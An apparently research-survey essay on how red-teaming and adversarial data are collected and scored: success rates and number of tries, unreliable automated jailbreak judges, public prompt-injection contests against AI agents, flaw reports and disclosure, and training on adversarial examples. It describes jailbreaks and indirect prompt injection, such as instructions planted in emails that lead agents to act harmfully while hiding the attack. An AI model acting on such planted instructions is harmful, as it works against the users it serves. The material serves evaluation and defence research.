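Question answering should be easier to mark, since the right answer is a stretch of text in a passage. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions on Dynabench for a workshop contest. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing, and they noted each time they thought the platform had marked a question wrongly.

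| | Model wrong, by the annotators' account | Model right, by the annotators' account |
|---|---|---|
| Dynabench marked the attack a success | 45 | 2 |
| Dynabench marked the attack a failure | 10 | 43 |

The platform recorded 47 successes, but the annotators believed they had 55. They were judging their own questions, before any outside check, so their count may be a little generous. But the cause of most of the missed successes is easy to verify. Dynabench set its threshold for word overlap at 40%, measured by F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. One question asked what a film producer was working on. The right answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", and the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The answers share four words and have eleven in total, so F1 is 8/11, or 0.73, and the model passed even though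 it named the wrong film. Two of the recorded successes were false because the annotators had selected the wrong answer text by mistake.

An annotator working alone needed nearly 26 minutes per recognised success, and sessions with two or three people took more person-hours. The contest also required an explanation of the question and a hypothesis about the model's failure, but only for successful attacks. Presumably annotators were never asked for these on the ten missed successes, so the fault in the success mark would also have left the dataset without ten explanations.

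Romero Diaz and colleagues noticed that the model preferred short answers and began asking for things like the "full location" of a plot, so that a short answer would be incomplete. Some of these questions were unnatural, and the team suggested that platforms score naturalness too.

### What makes two success rates comparable

The attack success rates of two models are comparable only if the attackers pursued the same goals, had the same number of tries at each goal, and had the same judge decide whether they succeeded. The number of tries is the easiest of these to overlook. If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the same model could have a reported success rate of 5% with one try per goal or 64% with 20, because the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰.

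Converting one of these figures into the other requires knowing how the chance of success varies between goals. Suppose half the goals succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average for a single try is still 5%, but after 20 tries only about 44% of the goals will have succeeded at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues found a real case of this when they put 100 forbidden requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and drew 49 replies to each under many settings. When they made the replies more random, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20%, except at the most extreme settings. Over the same range, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because many requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working.

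This affects published claims about which attacks are best. In the published comparison of 392 tries with one, the research team had reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method, which got 392 tries, and 0.31 for a rival, which got one. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new medical treatment by survival after two years and the old one by survival after three. They also sent each of another team's 160 forbidden requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times with the randomness turned up, without using any attack method. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of that team's 17 attack methods had scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the judges were not identical, but much of the attack method's success may have come from repeated tries.

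Many of the same 160 requests also weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites structure their paid subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activity against the policy they were supposed to violate. They found that answering would clearly violate it in one case and clearly not in two, while the other seven were borderline. This helps explain why the models complied with between 31% and 52% of the full set without any attack. Anyone who had to explain the harm in a reply about dating apps would have noticed the problem, but if evaluators record only success, such replies count toward the success rate.

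Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that the number of tries allowed can reverse the ranking of attack methods. They tested two methods on the same model, one that repeatedly rewrites the request and one that wraps it in a story. The rewriting method led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 replies per request and the story method only one. When each method was limited to five replies, the rewriting method trailed by 50 points. For this second comparison they also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting method ran, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal. The test covered only 50 requests, and they do not claim statistical significance.

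### Automated judges

Large experiments produce too many replies for people to read, so researchers usually have a program decide which attacks worked. The simplest programs search each reply for refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if they find none. Others are classifiers trained on human judgements, or general language models given written grading instructions.

Nguyen and colleagues applied one judge of each type to eight attack methods on three open models. Their results differed most for an attack that translates the request into a language for which the model has had little training data. The phrase-matching judge counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, the classifier 62.7%, and the language model 2.7%. The attack therefore ranked first of the eight for two of the judges and last for the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies from one target model and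 found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. For another attack, the classifier counted no successes and the language model counted 37.3%, so neither was stricter across all attacks. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels, so they could not measure how often each judge was wrong.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) has such labels for 596 replies, each the majority verdict of three people. By those verdicts, 45% of the replies were successes. The table gives each judge's precision (the share of its success marks that people agreed with) and recall (the share of real successes that it caught). The last column is calculated from those figures.

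| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, with instructions | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with instructions | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with instructions | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 3% |

The reported rate for one set of replies could be anything from 3% to 53%. The three general models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger models might do much better. The classifier also had an advantage because the replies came from the set its developers used to validate it.

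That advantage seems to matter. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested the same HarmBench classifier and three other judges on newer attacks and target models, using 6,642 human labels. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only a little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged as few as 45% of one model's replies to plain requests, compared with 90% in Gao's test. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the judges' poor performance to the change in material, because attacks distort a model's replies and each model has its own style. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had already examined how changes of style alter judges' error rates, using 300 examples.

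Some of the drop must also come from how Schwinn and colleagues chose their replies. To save money, they had people label only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, and kept many replies that the other judge had wrongly marked as harmful. Their results are a fair warning about the replies that researchers count as successes, but they underestimate how often a judge is right about replies in general.

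Both papers suggest multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's data, this gives 53% × 0.84, or about 44%, close to the true 45%. The correction doesn't help when a judge misses most successes, since it would only lower the 8% from Qwen2.5-7B further. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, it moved an attack that samples a large number of replies from the highest success rate to the lowest. The more replies an attack generates, the more chances it has to produce a harmless one that the judge marks as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several apparent successes for a request before counting the attack on it as successful.

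Adding more automated judges helps less than one might expect. For several kinds of request, the judges in this study agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. High agreement among them may only mean that they share a weakness, so it is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have read the rule and the reply. Evaluations usually still need a sample of human verdicts, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target model and attack method.

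### Competitions scored by success

Recording only whether an attack succeeded allows much larger contests than would be possible if each attack needed a written explanation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The targets were AI agents, models that can act through tools such as an email account or a code editor. Attackers planted instructions in material the agent would read, such as an incoming email, and tried to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. Excluding exact duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The prize money comes to less than $5 per success, not counting the cost of building and running the contest.

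In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken a specified action, such as marking a certain email as read. This is more reliable than judging whether text is harmful, because whether the agent took the action is a matter of fact. A language model then scored from 0 to 10 how well the agent's final message met conditions such as hiding the attack, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. The organisers took this threshold from earlier contests and did not test it on the new data.

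The success rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 times. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts, which gives rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that count towards the results, or 35%. A published success rate therefore needs to state whether it is per attempt, per submission or per scenario.

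Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and varied the order in which the models appeared. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. The researchers believe the ranking reflects real differences but warn against reading the success rates as measures of security in ordinary use. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the contest, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

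The stored attacks have remained useful for longer. Dziemian and colleagues picked 2,679 successful ones, up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Unlike in the open contest, every model that could handle the material faced the same attacks and the same judges. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer can use these results to identify the most serious attacks without any explanation from the people who wrote them. Some attacks failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten, so a single recorded success is weak evidence of how reliably an attack works.

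The organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on the open ones, and gave the complete data to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. They published only 95 of the attacks, all on an open model and none effective against the closed models in the contest. The contest had not recorded which strategies people used, so the organisers had to use language models to label the attacks afterwards.

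*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier and larger contest on the same platform, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times. An automated judge ruled first, and experts from the British and American institutes could settle appeals. Appeals probably catch missed successes better than false ones, because contestants have no reason to dispute a win. One model was added late, after attackers had had weeks of practice, and the organisers caution that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

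They turned 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark and reported the results after 1, 10 and 100 tries. With one try, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten, they succeeded in close to 100% of the scenarios for most models. Readers can use these results to compare models at the same number of tries, and calculating them requires recording only whether each try succeeded.

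## Red teaming that adds strategy labels and written reports

Ganguli and colleagues had attackers write down a plan before each conversation but made little use of the plans. Later projects have also collected more than whether each attack succeeded, and have tried to use the extra information. Some ask the attacker only to pick a strategy from a list. Others require a report that argues, with data, that the model does not do what its developer claims.

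### Choosing a strategy from a list

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest in which participants looked for prompts that seemed harmless but made text-to-image models produce unsafe images. The site returned up to 12 images for each prompt. A participant who found a harmful one selected it and answered four questions: which strategy the prompt used, how the prompt would read if it described the image openly, what kind of harm the image showed, and which group it targeted, if any. The first answer is an attack description and the other three make up a short harm explanation, but the form had no question about why the model had failed.

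In the first round, in 2023, 88 people submitted 1,518 pairs of prompt and image. For half of the submissions, participants ticked "no concrete attack used". Quaye and colleagues think this fits the contest's aim of finding prompts that fail for no obvious reason. Participants may also have ticked that box because it was the easiest choice. They earned points when raters judged the prompt safe and the image unsafe, with a bonus for variety, so they had little reason to think hard about the strategy question.

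The organisers' list also left out two broad kinds of strategy, which the researchers found by reading the free-text answers and sorting them by hand. They did this because participants had ticked "no concrete attack" or "other" in 56% of submissions. A fixed list is quick to fill in and its answers are easy to count, but someone has to read free text occasionally to keep the list up to date.

For verification, five trained raters answered the same questions about every submission. Participants ticked the strategy label for coded language 147 times, while at least three of the five raters ticked it for 336 submissions. Participants used another label 164 times, but three raters agreed on it only once. These totals do not show how often the two groups agreed about a particular prompt, but the groups were clearly using the labels differently. This is not surprising, since raters had to guess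 from the prompt what the participant meant.

Raters agreed with participants' harm labels more often when the harm was obvious. Participants reported sexually explicit images 821 times, and at least three raters did so 769 times. Participants reported stereotypes and bias 407 times, and at least three raters did so 3 times. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds affect what they recognise as a stereotype, and they acknowledge that the raters were probably a less diverse group than the participants. A ticked box does not help a rater from another background see what the participant saw. Each rater spent a little over five minutes on a submission, which comes to more than 600 hours for the round.

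### Whether the prompts or the strategies did the work

After four rounds, the dataset held 6,105 prompts. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) expanded it with language models. They chose 1,000 prompts as seeds and drew seven strategies from the participants' annotations. Four language models then wrote variants of each seed using each strategy. The team kept only the most dissimilar variants, which left 27,650 new prompts, and gave these to five image models.

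The language models applied all seven strategies to every seed, whatever strategy its author had reported. The participants' labels therefore influenced what the models wrote only by contributing to the list of strategies.

To see what the seeds and the strategies each contributed, the team also generated about 1,000 prompts from each alone. Three automated classifiers classified the images.

| Source of the prompts | Flagged by nudity classifier | Flagged by sexual-content filter | Flagged by general classifier | Different places named |
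|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original participants | 41% | 15% | 18% | 58 |
| Seeds only | 40% | 3% | 17% | 186 |
| Strategies only | 51% | 2% | 12% | 130 |
| Seeds and strategies | 31% | 36% | 12% | 535 |

The first row is not quite comparable with the others, because it covers only images that participants had already picked out as unsafe. Compared with using the seeds alone, adding strategies reduced the share of flagged images on two classifiers and raised it from 3% to 36% on the third. The third classifier is a filter for sexual content, but it flagged 41% of the images from seeds about bias and 40% of those from sexual seeds, so some of the apparent gain is probably false alarms.

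The combined set named far more places, but it was also about 27 times as large as either of the others, and varying the places named was one of the seven strategies. Either ingredient could produce unsafe images without the other, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often with both. The strategies may have added variety, but the experiment does not show how much of the variety came from having more prompts.

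### Labels that researchers add afterwards

Researchers can label the attacks themselves instead of asking the attackers to do it. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students at a university in Rome attack a small Italian language model in two-hour sessions. The students produced 1,364 conversations, and 185 succeeded. The researchers then labelled the techniques in each conversation, using seven families of techniques that they had assembled from earlier work and adjusted to fit what the students did. They report no measure of agreement, so it is hard to know whether another reader would have chosen the same labels.

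The labels let the researchers calculate a success rate for each family. The rates ranged from 9.4% to 17.2%, compared with 6.4% for conversations in which the student simply asked. These figures are rough because students chose their own techniques and the nine tasks differed greatly in difficulty, with 48% of attacks succeeding in one task. A technique could look strong just because students used it on an easy task.

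The researchers also tested whether the scheme could help a model detect attacks. They gave GPT-5 the student's side of 91 successful conversations and asked whether the student was trying to get around the model's restrictions. GPT-5 recognised 60 of the 91 (65.9%) without the scheme in its instructions and 71 (78.0%) with it, gaining 13 conversations and losing two. If the scheme made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

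However, all 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%. The scheme may simply have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation, and ruling that out would have required harmless conversations as well. The researchers had also adjusted the scheme to fit the test conversations, so it might not do as well on others.

In a second test, GPT-5 was asked to name the techniques the student had used. It found 22% of the researchers' top-level labels without the scheme and 26% with it. GPT-5 may be poor at this task, or the labels may be ones that careful readers would dispute. An agreement figure for the human annotators would have helped show which. In both tests, when GPT-5 was given the scheme, it was as a description in the instructions. The labels on individual conversations were used only to score GPT-5's answers in the second test.

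### Reasons that someone has to read

A team can also get strategy labels by deciding in advance what each attacker should try. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had a program write the instructions for each attack. The instructions specified which rule to get the model to break, how aggressive to be, what sort of use to imitate and, for some rules, which demographic group to target. The attacker chose only the topic. Following these instructions, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot.

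Because the program made these choices at random, the researchers could compare conditions more fairly than in the classroom exercise. They found, for instance, that the chatbot's tendency to produce hate speech or stereotypes depended on particular combinations of race and gender, which they would have missed by looking at race and gender separately. This analysis needed only the assigned instructions and the ratings.

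The people who judged the conversations wrote the explanations. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and gave their reasons in a few sentences. If their ratings differed by two or more points, an arbiter read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave a third rating and explained it. The researchers kept all three ratings and explanations. Arbiters were told in their instructions that neither annotator would learn the decision, presumably so that they would feel free to disagree.

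These reasons are harm explanations, and arbiters use them immediately. In one case, the annotators disagreed about whether the chatbot had shown bias by naming only conservative women when asked for controversial ones. The arbiter granted that the list was one-sided, tried to think of other women who belonged on it, and mostly sided with the annotator who saw no violation. Weidinger and colleagues report that arbiters usually agreed in part with each annotator and weighed their arguments.

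It is less clear that the reasons improved the verdicts. Weidinger and colleagues do not report how often arbitration changed a result, and they did not compare these arbiters with others who saw no reasons. Agreement across all the raters, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic related to Fleiss's kappa), was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to broken or not broken. The second figure is close to what Ganguli and colleagues found when they reduced their ratings to success or failure, although the two studies used different measures and different attacks.

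The reasons were more clearly useful for finding out why people disagreed, since the ratings alone would have shown only that they did. Some annotators thought that a story containing a stereotype "promoted" it, while others thought it merely described it. Some excused the chatbot if it had added a disclaimer, and others blamed the attacker for tricking it. A team that sees these disagreements can rewrite the rule to settle them.

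Members of the targeted group were also more likely to judge that the chatbot had broken the rule. They did so in 45% of conversations about hate speech or stereotypes, compared with 38% or 39% for other annotators in the paper's tables, although its text gives 30%. The reasons annotators gave partly explain the gap, since those from outside the group seemed more likely to cite a refusal or disclaimer when they judged that the chatbot had not broken the rule.

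Participants spent 1,614 hours attacking and 1,622 hours judging, or nearly 12 minutes of each per conversation. A team that wants written reasons from two annotators and sometimes an arbiter should expect judging to take about as long as the attacks. How much of the judging time was spent writing is unknown.

### Reports that have to prove a flaw

The organisers of a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 asked for much more. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 "flaw reports" over two days. A flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the developers' stated purpose for the model. To make this testable, the developers wrote documentation with deliberately ambitious claims about what the model could do and what its safety filter would stop.

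A report had to include a set of prompts with the model's outputs, and an argument that they contradicted the documentation. A panel judged it on three criteria:

- **Significance:** whether the problem matters.
- **Evidence:** whether the data support the claim.
- **Consistency:** whether the behaviour violates the documentation.

This is closer to a harm explanation than an error explanation. Participants had to show what the model did wrong and that it did so systematically, but did not have to say what inside the model caused it.

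Unlike an ordinary record of successful attacks, these reports must show a systematic failure. Suppose a pharmacy's documentation says that its chatbot turns down 95% of requests for unsafe doses. A tester sends 60 such requests and gets three unsafe answers. Each of the three is a successful attack, but a 5% failure rate is what the documentation describes. Fifteen unsafe answers out of 60 would be evidence of a flaw. A reviewer needs to see the failed attacks as well to tell the two cases apart. The contest's software logged every prompt and output, so participants could not get away with reporting only their successful attacks.

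Most participants were used to proving that a break-in was possible, which takes only one example. Most reports came back at the first stage of review, most often because they gave a single example of a kind of failure that was already known. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel turned down his single prompts. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 award for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. The $50 award kept people interested but encouraged them to mass-produce small variations, much as pay per set had in Anthropic's exercise. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for single prompts that got around the model's restrictions. The engineer complained again, talked to the panel, and went on to win two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

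The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 fund, including the $1,000 bonus. The other $6,400 covers at most 12 awards of $500, so the panel accepted no more than about 6% of the 200 reports at the higher level. The rate might rise with practice, since several participants were writing good reports by the end.

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The panel gave a report a full review only if it passed quicker checks, but it still had to explain to participants in person what a good report looked like. Spot checks also found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data, so reviewers have to check the outputs even when a report is well written.

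The contest software gave participants no way to mark each output as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgements in the text of their reports. McGregor and colleagues call marking outputs the most valuable feature that organisers could add. Reviewers needed both the marks and the written explanations to check a claim about how often something happened.

Reviewing the reports also led the panel to discover a mistake in its own setup. The organisers had connected the safety filter, which was meant to block harmful exchanges, more permissively than they intended. When the filter detected a problem, it prompted the model to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself. Participants could not see this, so anyone who blamed the model's training for an unsafe answer might well have been wrong. The reports were still useful because they documented what the whole system did, and people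 who could inspect the system worked out the cause.

### How other researchers reuse the data

Most people who use red-teaming data did not collect it. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who work with such datasets, of whom 12 had created their own and 10 had reused existing ones. Most interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the findings apply more to academic research than to practice inside companies.

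Twenty of the 22 interviewees saw red teaming as a search for prompts that work. They cared about how many attacks succeeded and how varied the prompts were. Recording only whether each attack succeeded is nearly enough for that purpose. Several interviewees chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made the results comparable.

Anyone who reuses a dataset also takes on its creators' idea of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that interviewees rarely questioned the categories they inherited. One interviewee who did question them removed 100 prompts about copyright from a well-known benchmark because the labels did not fit his understanding of copyright violation. He may have been right, but after such changes two papers can report success rates under the same benchmark name while counting different things. If each prompt had come with an explanation of its harm, he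 could have checked his own view against it.

Explanations might also have saved some of the work of finding duplicates. An interviewee who had used a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions found that most entries were rewordings of the same few. Without explanations, someone would have to read the prompts to notice this.

Longer records are less practical at large scale. One interviewee, who had helped run a competition with more than two million chats, said hiring people to read them all was infeasible. Only eight of the 22 reported any human evaluation, and most of the others relied on automated judges. Another interviewee complained that nobody examines closely enough how good those judges are. If few people have time to read the outputs, even fewer will read a paragraph about each one. Written reasons are therefore more likely to be read in projects that assign someone to read them,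 as STAR did, or that collect a few hundred reports instead of a few million chats.

### Publishing an attack with its explanation

An explanation that helps an engineer find related failures can help an attacker find them too. The risk depends on the kind of explanation. A harm explanation covers what was wrong with the output and which rule it broke, so it gives an attacker little help. The reasons that Weidinger and colleagues print, for example, would not show a reader how to repeat the attack. An attack description or an accurate error explanation is riskier, because it applies to prompts that nobody has written yet.

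Leaving out the explanation gives little protection if the prompts are public, because a successful prompt already contains much of what an attacker needs and a capable model can supply some of the rest. In the *From Seed to Harvest* experiment, language models that saw only the original prompts, without the strategies behind them, wrote new ones that two of the three classifiers flagged almost as often. Withholding the prompts and sharing only the strategies did not work well either, since the models still produced unsafe images.

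*From Seed to Harvest* withholds the newly generated prompts to discourage misuse. But the seeds and the code are public, and the paper reports that the whole expansion took about 12 hours of computing time, so withholding the prompts would delay a determined attacker only briefly. Dziemian and colleagues were stricter. They shared the attacks from their contest on AI agents privately with the companies and published only a few. That seems a better model for explained attacks, because it gives the full record to the people who can repair the fault while still publishing enough for others to understand the problem.

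By contrast, Giarrusso and colleagues published their whole dataset, including the labels. This probably added little risk, because their scheme mostly organises techniques that other papers had already described, and the target was a small open model. Publishing would be harder to defend for a new technique that worked on a widely used system.

The DEF CON contest had another option because its reports were about documentation. When the panel accepted a flaw, the developers could warn users by correcting their public claims about the model, without giving them the prompts. McGregor and colleagues still want more disclosure. They recommend a public list of successful reports, and perhaps of unsuccessful ones, so that participants can see what is expected and reviewers receive fewer duplicates. They would also like a permanent public database of flaws, like the US government's database of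 software vulnerabilities.

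## Training experiments with and without explanations

Many developers collect attacks to train better models. For that purpose, explanations are worth collecting only if a model learns more from an explained attack than from the same attack with just a label. The direct test is to train two copies of a model on identical examples and give only one of them the explanations. Most experiments with adversarial data instead compare training on attacks with training on ordinary examples, using only labels for both. They still show how much a model can learn from records of only whether attacks succeeded. Apart from one defence published in 2026, the experiments used language models released by 2020, so their scores are out of date, but the differences between kinds of training data may have held up longer.

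### Replacing ordinary examples with attacks

Nie and colleagues compared training sets of equal size. They trained one copy of RoBERTa only on ordinary NLI pairs, taken from the photo-caption corpus of Bowman and colleagues and from MultiNLI, a later corpus with a wider range of text. For another copy, they replaced some of those pairs with the 162,865 training examples from Adversarial NLI. They made this comparison first with a reduced set of ordinary pairs and then with the full set of about 943,000. The table gives the percentage of development examples each copy labelled correctly. Guessing would score about 33%.

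| Training data | Adversarial round 1 | Adversarial round 2 | Adversarial round 3 | Photo captions | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced set, ordinary only | 45.1 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| Reduced set, part replaced by attacks | 72.6 | 42.9 | 42.0 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| Full set, ordinary only | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| Full set, part replaced by attacks | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 |

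Training on the attacks raised accuracy in every adversarial round, and replacing ordinary pairs with them caused almost no loss of accuracy on the ordinary tests. The copies trained only on ordinary pairs scored below chance in the second and third rounds because writers had chosen the examples in those rounds to fool models of the same kind.

However, a model can score 43% in the later rounds without much inference. Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI alone, once normally and once without the premises. On the test sets for the three rounds, the model trained normally scored 71.3%, 43.3% and 43.0%, and the model trained without premises scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%. Judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis requires reading the premise, so the second model must have relied on the wording of the hypotheses. For example, writers may use more negations in contradictions.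 Some of the improvement in the later rounds may therefore come from learning how writers word each kind of hypothesis. Nie and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the test sets are very hard. They point out that RoBERTa still reached about 86% on MultiNLI after training only on Adversarial NLI, so it must have learned a good deal about the task from the examples.

Tests built by other researchers give a better idea of what the model learned from the attacks. Each test targets one weakness, and none was written against a live model. When Nie and colleagues added the attacks to RoBERTa's training data, its accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms, but hardly changed on negation and word overlap. Writers in the first two rounds had relied heavily on numbers, so it makes sense that the model improved most on numerical reasoning.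 The training set with attacks was also larger, which may account for part of the gain.

### Successful attacks or every attempt

Most of the training examples in Adversarial NLI are failed attacks. The dataset contains about 16,000 confirmed model errors, and 6,400 are in the development and test sets. That leaves roughly 10,000 among the 162,865 training examples, or 6%. The rest are mainly hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, so nobody verified them and no writer had to give a reason.

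Nie and colleagues compared equal numbers of confirmed errors and unverified examples as training data. The confirmed errors were much more valuable, especially in the later rounds, where a model trained on unverified examples did no better than chance. But the confirmed errors had fooled a model and other people had checked their labels, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The development sets also contain only confirmed errors, which favors training data of the same kind.

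Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) separated some of these effects in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, a randomized study. They randomly assigned writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups wrote five questions per passage, drawing on the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, for the same base pay. The study cost about $50,000 and took seven months. Because the assignment was random, any differences between the groups' questions must come from the collection method or from chance.

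The researchers then built three training sets with the same number of questions about each passage. For example, if two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, the first set included those two. The second set included two questions chosen at random from the same five. The third included two questions about the same passage from the writers who had worked without a model. Each set contained about 11,300 questions.

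To see how well the training carried over, the researchers tested the resulting models on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources. The table gives the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, calculated from the published scores for each dataset.

| Model trained | Only questions that fooled BERT | Random questions by writers trying to fool BERT | Questions written without a model |
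|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

All three models did worst after training on the successful attacks, much better after training on a random selection of attempts, and slightly better still after training on ordinary questions. The order differed on tests that resembled the training attacks. On an earlier set of questions that other researchers had collected by attacking BERT, RoBERTa answered 30.2% correctly after training on the successful attacks, 31.3% after training on the random selection, and 20.0% after training on ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that whatever benefit adversarial collection brings comes more from people's attempts to fool the model than from their success.

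Combining the attacks with existing data did not solve the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the 12 datasets after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the successful attacks reduced the average to 42.2%, while adding the random selection raised it to 47.0% and adding ordinary questions raised it to 47.7%. A team that kept only its successful attacks would have paid for 11,300 questions and ended up with a worse model for general use.

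One likely reason is that successful attacks don't represent the usual mix of questions in the task. Questions beginning with "when" made up 148 of the 1,130 development questions written without a model, but only 50 of those that had fooled BERT. For questions about who did something, the figures were 220 and 159. BERT was probably good at dates and names, and writers who noticed this moved on to other questions. A model trained only on successful attacks then saw too few of the easy questions that make up most tests.

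Bad labels may be another reason. Writers earned a $0.15 bonus whenever the model's answer was wrong, and Kaushik and colleagues had other people check only about a fifth of the questions, so many of the apparent successes may have been false, as in Adversarial NLI. Nie and colleagues had checked the labels of the successful attacks they trained on, which could explain much of the difference between the two studies.

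This is a problem for projects that ask for explanations only when an attack succeeds. Their explained examples would all be successful attacks, the kind that made the worst training set in the randomized study. A team could train only on these and lose the failed attempts, or include the failed attempts and have explanations for only a small part of its data. Asking for an answer explanation for every attempt would avoid this, but in Adversarial NLI it would have meant collecting about five times as many explanations.

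### Collecting for many rounds

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round of collection, so their writers attacked the same model throughout. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested whether attacks become more useful when people keep attacking a model as it improves. They ran 20 rounds with only ten premises, each a paragraph from an old book. Using so few premises let the model improve quickly, which gave a small-scale picture of what might happen over years of collection.

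The task was a simpler form of NLI, in which the hypothesis either followed from the premise or did not. One group of writers worked without a model, another attacked a model that never changed, and a third attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses. At least three other people then labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label, and the researchers kept it only if all three, or four out of five, agreed. This left about 7,700 hypotheses from the group without a model and 6,900 from the group with the changing model, including both failed and successful attacks.

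NLI researchers wrote the test's roughly 1,000 examples without a model and tried to cover many kinds of inference. People scored 93.2% on it. For the first four rounds, the ordinary examples produced the most accurate model. That model's accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on attacks kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the changing target reached 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples, which implies that the latter scored about 79%.

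Wallace and colleagues also trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the same three sets and found a similar pattern. ALBERT scored 83.1% with ordinary examples, 84.6% with attacks on the fixed model, and 85.8% with attacks on the changing one. The attacks therefore still helped a model that nobody had attacked, although their advantage was smaller.

Adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones because people took longer to write and check them. A team collecting them would therefore have half as many examples as a team spending the same amount on ordinary ones, and would take longer to overtake it than the comparison by rounds suggests. A team with a small budget might do better with ordinary examples, but adversarial examples look like the better choice for a large budget, because accuracy with ordinary examples had stopped rising and more of them would probably have added little.

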